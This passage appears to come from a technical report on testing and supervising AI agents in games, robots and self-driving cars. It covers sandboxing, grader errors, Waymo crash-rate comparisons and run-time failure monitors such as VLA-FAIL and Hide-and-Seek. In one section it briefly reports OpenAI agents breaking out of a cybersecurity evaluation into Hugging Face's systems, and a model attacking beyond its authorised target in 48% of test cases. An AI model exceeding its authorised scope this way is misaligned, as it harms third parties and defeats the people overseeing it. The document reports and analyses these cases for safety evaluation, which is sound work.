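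The SIMA Team acknowledges that SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether it has reached its goal. Its memory is short because a longer one would slow its responses. It also struggles with precise movements and with understanding complex scenes. Newer general models have done well in some unfamiliar games. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But Slay the Spire 2 is a turn-based card game, so it does not test the precise movements that SIMA 2 finds hard.

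### Supervising a game agent

Every action passes through the harness, so it is a natural place for controls. It can pause the game while a person decides, or require approval before certain actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the approval option for language-model agents in general. A developer might let an agent explore freely but require approval before it sells a rare item or overwrites a saved game.

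Step limits stop an agent from looping forever, but a fixed limit can end a slow run that is making progress. It is better to combine the limit with milestones, such as the 13 that *SpeedrunBench* tracks on the way to the first Pokémon badge. A supervisor could pause any run that takes twice the usual number of actions to reach the next milestone, then watch the replay to see whether the agent is stuck or just slow.

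Nobody can watch every replay, so developers rely on automatic graders, which make mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its grader passes every success and 5% of the failures. The grader will pass 145 runs, of which 45, or 31%, are failures. If the agent then trains on the passed runs, it will learn from those failures too.

The SIMA Team made its graders stricter because many of them read messages on the screen, which an agent can trigger by accident. For some tasks, the message now has to stay visible for several seconds. For others, the agent fails if it does too much after finishing, which tests whether it has recognised that the task is complete. The same SIMA 1 agent scored lower under the new rules.

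When no program can judge success, the SIMA Team asks five people to rate each video independently, because raters disagree. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right about 94% of the time. The gain is smaller if a bad camera angle misleads all of them. Developers can also use human ratings to check an automatic grader, as long as they sample both runs it passed and runs it failed.

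These methods assume that the developer controls the whole game. *PokéChamp* (2025) describes a Pokémon battle agent that played real people on an online ladder. A supervisor cannot pause such a match to think or rewind it after a mistake, and the time limit restricts how many moves ahead the agent can search. The agent's wins also affect the rankings of people who may not know they are playing against software.

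Before an agent enters a shared world, its developer should get the operator's permission and agree on rules. These could require the agent to identify itself, limit how many matches it plays, and forbid it to exploit bugs or harass people in chat. A private server is better for early tests. Developers can face restrictions even with a single-player game. The SIMA Team licensed the commercial games it used for training and evaluation, and Fujinuma and colleagues tell users of their benchmark to obtain lawful copies.

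### What carries over to physical machines

The ways agents fail in games carry over to the real world better than their failure rates do. A cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it collects could tip out the bin and start again, as the boat returned to its targets. But a 1% failure rate in a game does not predict 1% on a road or in a kitchen. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The SIMA Team found that SIMA 2 could navigate realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds, and suggests that such skills might eventually transfer to robots. But finding a landmark in a generated street does not show that an agent can handle friction, weight or a worn gripper.

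Supervision that relies on undoing mistakes in a game does not work for robots or cars. A robot's operator can stop the arm but cannot restore a broken plate, and pausing a car's software does not stop the car. Exploration habits learned in a game can also be harmful in the physical world. Trying every door and lever helps an agent in a game, but a household robot should not turn a gas tap to find out what it does.

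Game failures have minor consequences only while the simulator is isolated from real systems. An agent that can only press keys in one game has few ways to cause outside harm, but one that can run code or control a whole computer may be able to reach files, accounts and the internet. In an additional test, ARC Prize let Astra write its own programs inside a sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep software away from other systems. Astra built maze solvers and planning tools, and ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out.

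In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond the cybersecurity evaluation they were in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, and finding no cases in one test does not rule out rare ones.

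A game agent stuck on an impossible level is in a similar position if its tools can act outside the game. Its developer should cut off network access, keep real passwords and accounts off the machine, and run the scorer and the stop control where the agent cannot change them.

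## Testing an agent and measuring its failure rate

The developer of a game agent can run it on ten thousand new levels overnight and count the failures. Physical trials take too long to run in such numbers, so the developers of physical agents begin with cheap tests that only resemble the real task and move towards the real task as their evidence improves.

| Stage | What it can show | What it misses |
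|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives or tasks | Whether new software interprets the recording correctly and where it would have acted differently | What would have happened next |
| Interactive simulation | How an encounter ends, across thousands of variations | Failures that depend on details the simulator gets wrong |
| Closed course or mock kitchen | How real sensors, brakes and motors perform in a staged hazard | Hazards that nobody thought to stage |
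| Supervised operation | How the agent copes with real surroundings | What it would have done if the supervisor had not stepped in |
| Limited release | Whether the agent and its support staff manage without a supervisor on the spot | Rare failures |
| Measurement in service | The actual rate of harm | Faults in software too new to have a record |

Replay is limited because a recording can't respond to what the new software does. Suppose a car braked for a cyclist, and the new software would have steered around him instead. The recorded cyclist carries on as if the car had braked, so the replay is uninformative once the new software's actions differ from the recorded ones. To test the software beyond that point, a developer needs a simulator in which the cyclist can react.

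Developers also return to the early stages of testing whenever they find a fault. After the collision in which a Waymo car's software lost or overrode a police officer's order to stop, engineers could replay the log to find where the software went wrong, vary the encounter in simulation, and restage it on a closed course with an actor in uniform.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can be wrong about how things look, how they move or how people behave. Errors in simulating contact matter most for robots, because a small error in friction can determine whether a cup slips. For self-driving cars, a bigger problem is simulated people who are too polite or too predictable.

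*TeraSim* (2025) describes simulated traffic in which the other road users respond to the car under test. Its developers ran about 6,000 episodes with the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated one crash every 240 miles, a crash rate about 2,000 times their figure for an average human driver. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect something, such as a pedestrian. The estimate could also be too high if the simulated drivers are more aggressive than real ones. Checking this would require comparing it with the same software's crash record on real roads.

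Some newer simulators generate the world as video using a "world model", a neural network that predicts what the sensors would record after each action. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) introduces one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo explains that methods for reconstructing a recorded scene break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded that view. The world model generates the missing parts, so engineers can ask whether a car that yielded could have gone ahead safely, or add snow to a street where it never snows.

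The announcement includes a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. Two months later, a Waymo car in Texas slowed down for a flooded road and then drove into the water. Waymo's ability to simulate a flood evidently doesn't show that it has tested how the car responds to one. Waymo also gives no figures on how often events in its simulated world end as they would on a real road.

Robot researchers have published such comparisons. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The model that controls the robot, called a policy, receives an image and chooses an action. The world model then generates the next image, and the two alternate until the attempt ends. Researchers compare each policy's success rate in the generated world with its rate on a real robot. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) had a vision-language model judge each attempt from the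 video.

Predicted success rates can correlate very closely with real ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each with the same 90 sessions. But the world model received each session's sequence of actions and only had to predict their results. That appears easier than the full loop, in which one wrong image can change the policy's next action. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, from 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each policy. People also labelled how the attempts failed, and the mix of failures in the generated videos broadly matched the real one.

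Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the world model predicts 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is 1, but the weakest policy's predicted rate is more than twice its real rate. World models often overestimate success in this way. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it tested made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) explains that world models tend to show a completed grasp when the real gripper would have missed. Further training reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although this was measured against a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

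The ranking can be wrong too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some world models that generated images quickly, in two refinement steps, ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on the real robot. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that these evaluations are useful for ranking policies even though the predicted rates do not always match the real ones. For now, generated worlds are a reasonable way to choose which policies to test in real trials, but a poor basis for stating a failure rate.

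### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

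A robot that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20 could therefore still fail about 14% of the time. To show a failure rate below 5%, it needs 59 successes in a row, and for 1% it needs 299. The game developer who tests an agent on ten thousand levels overnight can show a failure rate below 0.03% if the agent passes them all, at least for levels of that kind.

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

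2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles has almost reached the first figure, but Waymo says that is too few to test for a difference in fatalities.

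The calculation also assumes that all miles are independent and equally risky, which is doubtful. Cars that share software tend to fail together, as when seven of them entered the same construction zone in one day. A million miles on familiar streets also provide less information than a million miles in varied places. Suppose, for example, that the robot's 20 successes came from five trials in each of four kitchens. If the robot either always works in a given kitchen or never does, the tester has four independent results, not 20, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 14% to 53%.

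The other doubtful assumption is that the agent stays the same. If a fleet takes years to drive 275 million miles, its software will have changed many times, and the record of a retired version is only indirect evidence about its replacement. Discarding the record after every update would be too strict, since most of the software carries over, but even a small change can introduce a new fault.

The same arithmetic applies to limited releases. A hundred cars that each drive 1,300 miles a week cover 520,000 miles in four weeks. If a fault never appears in that time, its rate could still be nearly six per million miles, which would mean 23 occurrences a week in a fleet that drives four million miles a week.

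### Fair trials for robots

Comparing two policies takes more trials than people tend to expect. If each is tested in 20 trials, two equally good policies would differ by four or more successes about 30% of the time, so a result of 16 successes against 12 is only weak evidence that the first policy is better.

The people running the trials can also bias them without meaning to. An operator who knows the robot is running the new policy may place the cup a little closer or count a doubtful grasp as a success. If the old policy runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a change in sunlight or a loosening gripper could explain the difference in their results. The remedy, long used in medicine, is to hide from the operator which policy is running and to choose the order at random.

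*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, compared robot policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, in simulation and on real robots. The policies trained on many tasks were more successful and more robust, and they learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. The trials were blind and randomised, so the operators' expectations are unlikely to explain these results.

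A single laboratory can test robots only in its own surroundings. RoboArena, which Atreya and colleagues introduced in 2025, spreads the work over several institutions that use the same type of robot. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record the one they prefer. The system combines these comparisons into a ranking. It covers far more variety than a fixed set of tasks, but the result is less definite because a ranking doesn't show how often a robot will fail.

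### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), written by Waymo's own researchers and published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison cited on Waymo's safety data page. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's rates were statistically significantly lower than the human benchmarks for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

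Waymo's newer totals, to June 2026, use the same methods. The smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is 48%, for front-to-rear collisions, probably in part because a car can do little about being hit from behind. The 95% reduction in serious crashes rests on only about three events, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

An independent study supports the general finding with a smaller figure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger wrote *Rise of the machines* (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the narratives of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision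 Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Chance variation in the count of 64 crashes could alone put the reduction anywhere from 60% to 76%.

The results vary a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. This is plausible because Waymo's own page shows a 90% reduction there in injury crashes, which people report more reliably than minor damage. The two sources cover different periods, however, which may also explain some of the difference.

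Uneven reporting makes it hard to compare robotaxi crash rates with those of human drivers. IIHS estimates that people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, while robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. Federal crash records are also easy to misread. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Fleets tow cars that cannot restart their software, so a tow is weak evidence of damage. The companies also write the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model work out from these who hit whom, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle.

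A second objection is that none of these comparisons includes freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The results therefore don't support freeway service, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. Waymo's benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its cars have almost no experience of snow.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Jang found that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are down 82%, the same reduction as for injury crashes. This is a good argument against the idea that empty seats explain most of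 the benefit.

Waymo's page also combines data from every software version. Most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, but the totals could still hide a bad release. If an update doubled the current rate of injury crashes, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have about 21 a month instead of 11, and someone would probably notice. Serious crashes happen only about twice a year at the current rate, so a doubling of that rate could go undetected for years.

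Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so the public can't calculate their crash rates. Jang therefore compares the mix of crash types, which shows how robotaxis crash but not how often.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to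 the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo said that its car slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed or probable cause.

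In simulations before release, Waymo uses a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. It calls this model NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

The claim is sensitive to the driver's reaction time assumed in the model. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared from 17 mph, braking 0.3 seconds earlier accounts for the whole difference between hitting the girl at 6 mph and at 14 mph.

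A more basic objection is that the comparison seems to begin too late. It assumes the human is driving at the Waymo's speed and compares only how soon each brakes. A careful parent driving past a queue of cars at drop-off time might already have slowed down. If the modelled driver is travelling at 17 mph and needs one second to start braking, she hits the child at 14 mph. If she is travelling at 15 mph and the child appears at the same distance, she hits the child at about 8 mph, and at 13 mph she stops in time. On these assumptions, slowing by 4 mph beforehand does more good than the software's faster reaction.

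Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people. The car may have done better than most drivers who pass that school but still have driven too fast for a street where a child could run out.

### Low crash rates and repeated rule-breaking

KQED also reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses by November 2025. Riggs disputes that the cars were entirely at fault in all of them. Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin is still 84% below the human benchmark, which is possible because most violations hurt nobody. If one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child, the 19 passes would add 0.02 expected injuries to a record of about 11 injury crashes, too few for crash statistics to detect.

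People and software also tend to fail differently. Human crashes often come from lapses of attention that can occur anywhere, and a system that never gets tired avoids many of them. Software can drive well on ordinary streets but make the same mistake almost every time at a particular kind of bus stop. Ordinary streets make up nearly all the miles, so the average mostly reflects how the software drives there. Streetsblog USA points out that crash counts also leave out cars that block emergency vehicles or park in cycle lanes.

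An operator should measure the rate of such a fault per encounter rather than per mile. Nineteen illegal passes would be far worse in 50 encounters with stopped school buses than in 50,000. The operator can count encounters from its logs and can also stage them in a simulator or on a closed course.

Testers who create situations must choose which ones to test. Zheng and colleagues report that an older measure, the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate, is hard to interpret and only weakly related to finding faults. They favour scenario coverage, which counts the combinations of objects, positions, movements and conditions that the tests include. Six factors with five values each, such as weather, light, speed, road type, traffic and kind of closure, give 15,625 scenarios. A tester can include every pair of values in only 25 well-chosen tests, but these may miss a fault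 that needs three conditions at once. The collision with the car that the police officer had waved through may have involved such a fault, since it took an order to stop, a blocked view and a junction that looked empty.

Language models can write many more scenarios, though Zheng and colleagues warn that some will be physically impossible. Testing every scenario on a list also doesn't show how the agent would handle scenarios the list left out, or how often each scenario occurs on the road. A tester has to weight each scenario by that frequency to calculate a failure rate from the results.

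Formal verification proves mathematically that a system obeys a rule in every case that a model of the system allows, so it doesn't rely on sampling. This works for small, well-defined parts. For example, a program could check every combination of inputs to the stored stop order described earlier and confirm that the car never moves while the order is in force. Zheng and colleagues consider formal verification intractable for a whole embodied agent. "Do not harm humans" is too vague to state as a formula, and nobody can write a useful rule about individual pixels.

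Their alternative is to prove things about each part on stated assumptions about the others. For example, a car that travels at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to begin braking and slows at a rate *a* will stop before a stationary obstacle at distance *d* if

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

At 35 mph, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the left side comes to about 25 m. An engineer can prove that the braking software always respects this limit, provided the perception software reports every obstacle at least 25 m away. That condition is a claim about a neural network, and only testing can support it. If the cameras miss a white lorry against a bright sky until it is 15 m away, the car will hit the lorry even though the proof is correct.

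## Detecting failure while the agent is running

Testing can show that about 20 in every thousand runs will fail, but not which ones. A run-time monitor is software that watches an agent during operation to identify a failing run while there is still time to act. At each step it calculates a failure score, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Most of the monitors below were built for robot arms. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier monitors. Sentinel (2024) checked whether a robot's successive plans agreed and had a vision-language model answer questions about video of the task. FAIL-Detect (2025) compared ways to detect failure without recorded failures, and a learned model of normal observations did best. FIPER (2025) looked for unfamiliar observations combined with uncertainty about the next action, while SAFE (2025) learned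 from recorded successes and failures.

### Distance from normal runs

Robots often fail in situations unlike their training data. VLA-FAIL looks for unfamiliarity inside the model, in the numbers that its last layer uses to produce motor commands. These numbers are called features, and there are 1,024 of them for each step of an action chunk. The monitor works as follows:

1. Before operation, run the model over its fine-tuning data and record the features.
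2. Calculate their average, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together.
3. During operation, calculate the features, *f*, for the current observation.
4. Calculate how far *f* is from the average, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 gives *d* = 3 and *d*² = 9.

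When there are several features, the formula also detects unusual combinations of values. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are 2 above average, *d*² is about 4. If one is 2 above average and the other is 2 below, *d*² is 80, although neither value is unusual on its own.

Seligmann and colleagues had to adapt this method to VLAs that generate movements from random noise, because the noise changes the features even when the scene stays the same. They use one fixed noise sample for every calculation. They also calculate a separate distance for each step of the chunk and take the largest, which worked better than pooling all the steps.

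A robot may do well in a kitchen it has never seen, so an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a Mahalanobis monitor on the model OpenVLA. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that did not, was 67.0% on tasks the monitor had data for and 51.3% on new tasks. Random guessing would score 50%. Their monitor used different features from VLA-FAIL's, so the result does not show how VLA-FAIL would do on new tasks.

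### Disagreement between successive action chunks

A robot usually switches to a new action chunk before finishing the old one, so the unexecuted part of the old chunk covers the same moments as the beginning of the new one. If their planned hand positions for those moments keep differing, the model may no longer be following the task.

Suppose each chunk has *H* steps and the robot executes *R* of them. VLA-FAIL calculates the disagreement as

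ŝ_t = average over i and d of |a_{t−1}(R+i, d) − a_t(i, d)| / v_d

Here *a* is the planned position of the hand, *i* counts the overlapping steps, and *d* is one of the three directions in space. The divisor *v* is the range of planned positions in that direction, with a minimum value so that a nearly motionless robot does not produce huge scores.

For example, an old chunk might place the hand at 10, 11 and 12 cm, and the new one at 10, 9 and 8 cm. The differences are 0, 2 and 4 cm, which average 2 cm. The new movement spans 2 cm, so the disagreement in this direction is 1. If the new movement spanned 20 cm, the same average difference would give a disagreement of 0.1.

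A robot may also change its plan for a good reason, so the monitor smooths the result:

s_t = 0.9 s_{t−1} + 0.1 ŝ_t

If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score is 0.1 after one chunk and 0.65 after ten. For a robot that starts a new chunk every half second, ten chunks take five seconds, so this signal can come too late to prevent an accident that happens fast.

Sentinel's version of the check, STAC, generates many possible chunks at each moment and compares their distributions. VLA-FAIL needs only the chunk the robot was going to use anyway. Together, VLA-FAIL's two checks increased computing time from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA.

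Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real manipulation tasks, with about 80 runs per task and model, and on the simulated LIBERO-Plus benchmark. The two checks found different failures. When X-VLA operated a drawer, the distance check detected 96% of failures and the disagreement check 40%. When π0.5 handled blocks, the distance check detected only 3% and the disagreement check 82%. The disagreement check was most useful when the robot moved jerkily, and the distance check was most useful when it repeated a failed action endlessly or fell back on a default movement.

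VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. It detected every failure in X-VLA's kitchen task but only 33% in π0.5's mixer task, where a slower method from FIPER detected 77%. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly and VLA-FAIL did slightly worse, but VLA-FAIL did better on a measure that also rewards early detection.

### A classifier trained on past failures

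A developer who has recordings of failed runs can train a classifier, a program that learns to tell them from successful ones. But a recording usually has one label for the whole run. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, most of the movements in the "failed" run are good. SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, so it also trains on good movements marked as bad.

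Park and colleagues' Hide-and-Seek tries to find the bad part by itself. A small neural network with a memory of recent steps reads the VLA's internal features and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training compares a failed run with a successful one and penalises the network by

max(0, m − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run)

The margin, *m*, was 1 in most of the experiments. If the highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.7, and it disappears only when the scores reach 1 and 0. The network can put the high score at whichever step best distinguishes the failed run. Another part of the training finds the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

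Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with 12 other methods, including SAFE and the main components of Sentinel, FAIL-Detect and FIPER. In simulation, they used OpenVLA and π0 on ten long LIBERO tasks, and π0.5 on ten tasks from another benchmark, VLABench. They also ran π0.5 on a real robot, a UFactory xArm 6, on four tasks with cubes and four in a toy kitchen.

On tasks the monitor had not trained on, its balanced accuracy was 83.4% for OpenVLA, 89.2% for π0 and 71.3% for π0.5 on VLABench. On the real robot, it scored 91.4% on the new cube task and 97.2% on the new kitchen task, while the better version of SAFE scored 79.7% and 87.8%. Each of these real-robot results comes from only 40 runs of one new task. SAFE did slightly better on the familiar cube tasks, scoring 99.2% to the monitor's 96.6%.

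In the LIBERO tests, the alarms came before the failure began by 2% to 8% of the length of the run on average, which would be about one to five seconds in a one-minute task. This average covers only the failures that the monitor detected. GPT-5.2 identified the start of each failure from video, and human raters agreed with it in 90.7% of their checks.

The monitor needs about a millisecond per step, but training it requires examples of failure. Park and colleagues trained on 72 runs for each group of real tasks. Collecting dozens of failures is practical when the failure is a dropped carrot, but too dangerous when it is a kitchen fire.

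### A vision-language model that judges progress

Unlike the previous signals, a vision-language model can directly compare the scene with the instruction. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make two kinds of check. Before the robot starts, the model uses the instruction and an image to judge whether the proposed plan is correct. After each subtask, it compares images from before and after to judge whether the robot succeeded.

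To get enough examples of failure, Pacaud and colleagues altered successful runs. In simulation, they made the gripper miss or stay open. With real recordings, they kept the video but changed the instruction so that the movement no longer matched it. They also removed steps from plans or put them in the wrong order. The resulting collection has over 36,000 examples.

On three sets of real images that it had not trained on, Guardian judged 77% to 86% of subtasks correctly. On the two sets that included plans, it judged 70% and 89% of the plans correctly. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, came close on several of these tests. Guardian took 4.3 seconds per check when it wrote out its reasoning. A version that was trained on written reasoning but gave only an answer took 0.68 seconds and was slightly less accurate.

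Pacaud and colleagues then let the robot retry when Guardian reported a failure. Across three real-world tasks, successes rose from 34 to 44 out of 60 in normal runs, and from 9 to 38 out of 60 when people moved or swapped objects during the task. A model of the same kind that had not been trained on robot failures also raised successes in the disturbed runs, but it lowered them from 34 to 28 in normal runs.

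Park and colleagues found that another general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 71.2% on OpenVLA's tasks, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek. However, they counted a run as failed if the model judged any frame to be a failure. If a model wrongly flags 1% of frames and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of successful runs that have 100 frames. Requiring several failure judgements in a row might have improved Qwen3-VL-8B's result, but it would have delayed the alarm.

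### Predicting the consequences of an action

A scene can look normal just before a bad movement, such as when a cup is standing safely on a table but the next action chunk is about to push it off. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a monitor that evaluates the proposed movement as well as the present scene.

ReAP converts the camera images into a short list of numbers, *z*, and a detector computes a risk score from *z*. A second network uses *z* and the proposed actions to predict what *z* will be after the robot carries them out, and the same detector scores that prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is too high. Predicting *z* instead of generating future images keeps the computation small.

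Both networks learn from successful and failed runs. The target risk is 0 at every step of a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run. This rough assumption removes the need to mark when the failure began.

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP with OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO, and with π0.5 and Fast-WAM on simulated two-armed tasks. Balanced accuracy was between 77% and 87%. In three real-world tasks with π0.5, it was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. None of the comparison methods, which included SAFE, FIPER and STAC, had higher balanced accuracy on the real-world tasks, although SAFE scored higher than ReAP on cloth folding on a measure that also rewards early alarms.

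Prediction mainly helps by giving an earlier warning. For π0.5 in simulation, adding the predictor moved the average alarm from 36% to 31% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as detected at the end. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 79.5% to 78.5%. To check that the predictor used the proposed actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. With OpenVLA, this lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 76.4% to 66.5%.

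An early alarm is only useful if it is usually right. One comparison method raised its alarms even earlier, 16% of the way through π0's failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, close to the 50% that a monitor would get by raising an alarm at the start of every run.

The table compares the computing costs, which each team measured on different hardware.

| Monitor | When it checks | Added computing time | Does it need examples of failure? |
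|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL | Each new action chunk | 1 to 3 ms | No |
| Hide-and-Seek | Each step | About 1 ms | Yes |
| ReAP | Each observation and each proposed chunk | About 10 ms per observation and 14 ms per chunk | Yes |
| Guardian | The plan and the end of each subtask | 0.68 s, or 4.3 s with written reasoning | Yes, made from successful runs |

The accuracy figures are harder to compare. The better version of SAFE scored 82.3% with OpenVLA on familiar LIBERO tasks in Park and colleagues' tests, but 68.7% on the same tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests. The teams used different runs and set the threshold differently, so developers should compare monitors on recordings from the robot that will use them.

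### Setting the threshold

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and a high one misses failures. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold from successful runs so that false alarms stay below a target rate. With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, the steps are:

1. Record the highest failure score in each run.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the position of the threshold, (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95.
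4. Use the 95th smallest score, and raise an alarm whenever a new run goes above it.

The method works because a new successful run of the same kind, ranked together with the 99 calibration runs, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It sets off a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% chance. The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. For a particular set, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%.

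Thresholds based on few runs are less reliable. With 20 runs, the formula selects the highest score, so a single odd run can set the threshold too high. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 and attribute some missed failures to such outliers. False alarms can also exceed the target. In π0.5's drawer task, about a third of successful runs set off an alarm, although each of VLA-FAIL's two thresholds had a target of 5%. Using two checks contributes to this, because their false-alarm rates can add up to 10%.

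Some monitors use a threshold that changes during the task, since successful runs may vary more in the middle than at the start. Park and colleagues set the threshold at each step to the average score plus a margin based on the usual spread. For π0 on new tasks, this raised balanced accuracy to 89%, from about 70% with a constant threshold. A changing threshold is less suitable when runs differ greatly in length, because the same step may then belong to different stages of the task. Seligmann and colleagues kept a constant threshold for that reason.

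The guarantee limits false alarms on similar successful runs but not missed failures. A monitor that outputs one random number per run would also meet the 5% target but detect only about 5% of failures.

The guarantee also breaks under distribution shift, when new runs differ from those used for calibration. If the owner moves the robot to a brighter kitchen, every score might rise, and successful runs could constantly set off alarms. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only approximately for new tasks, because they calibrated the monitor on familiar ones. A developer should collect new calibration runs after changing the camera, the task or the model, even if the monitor's software has not changed.

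### Why most alarms can be false

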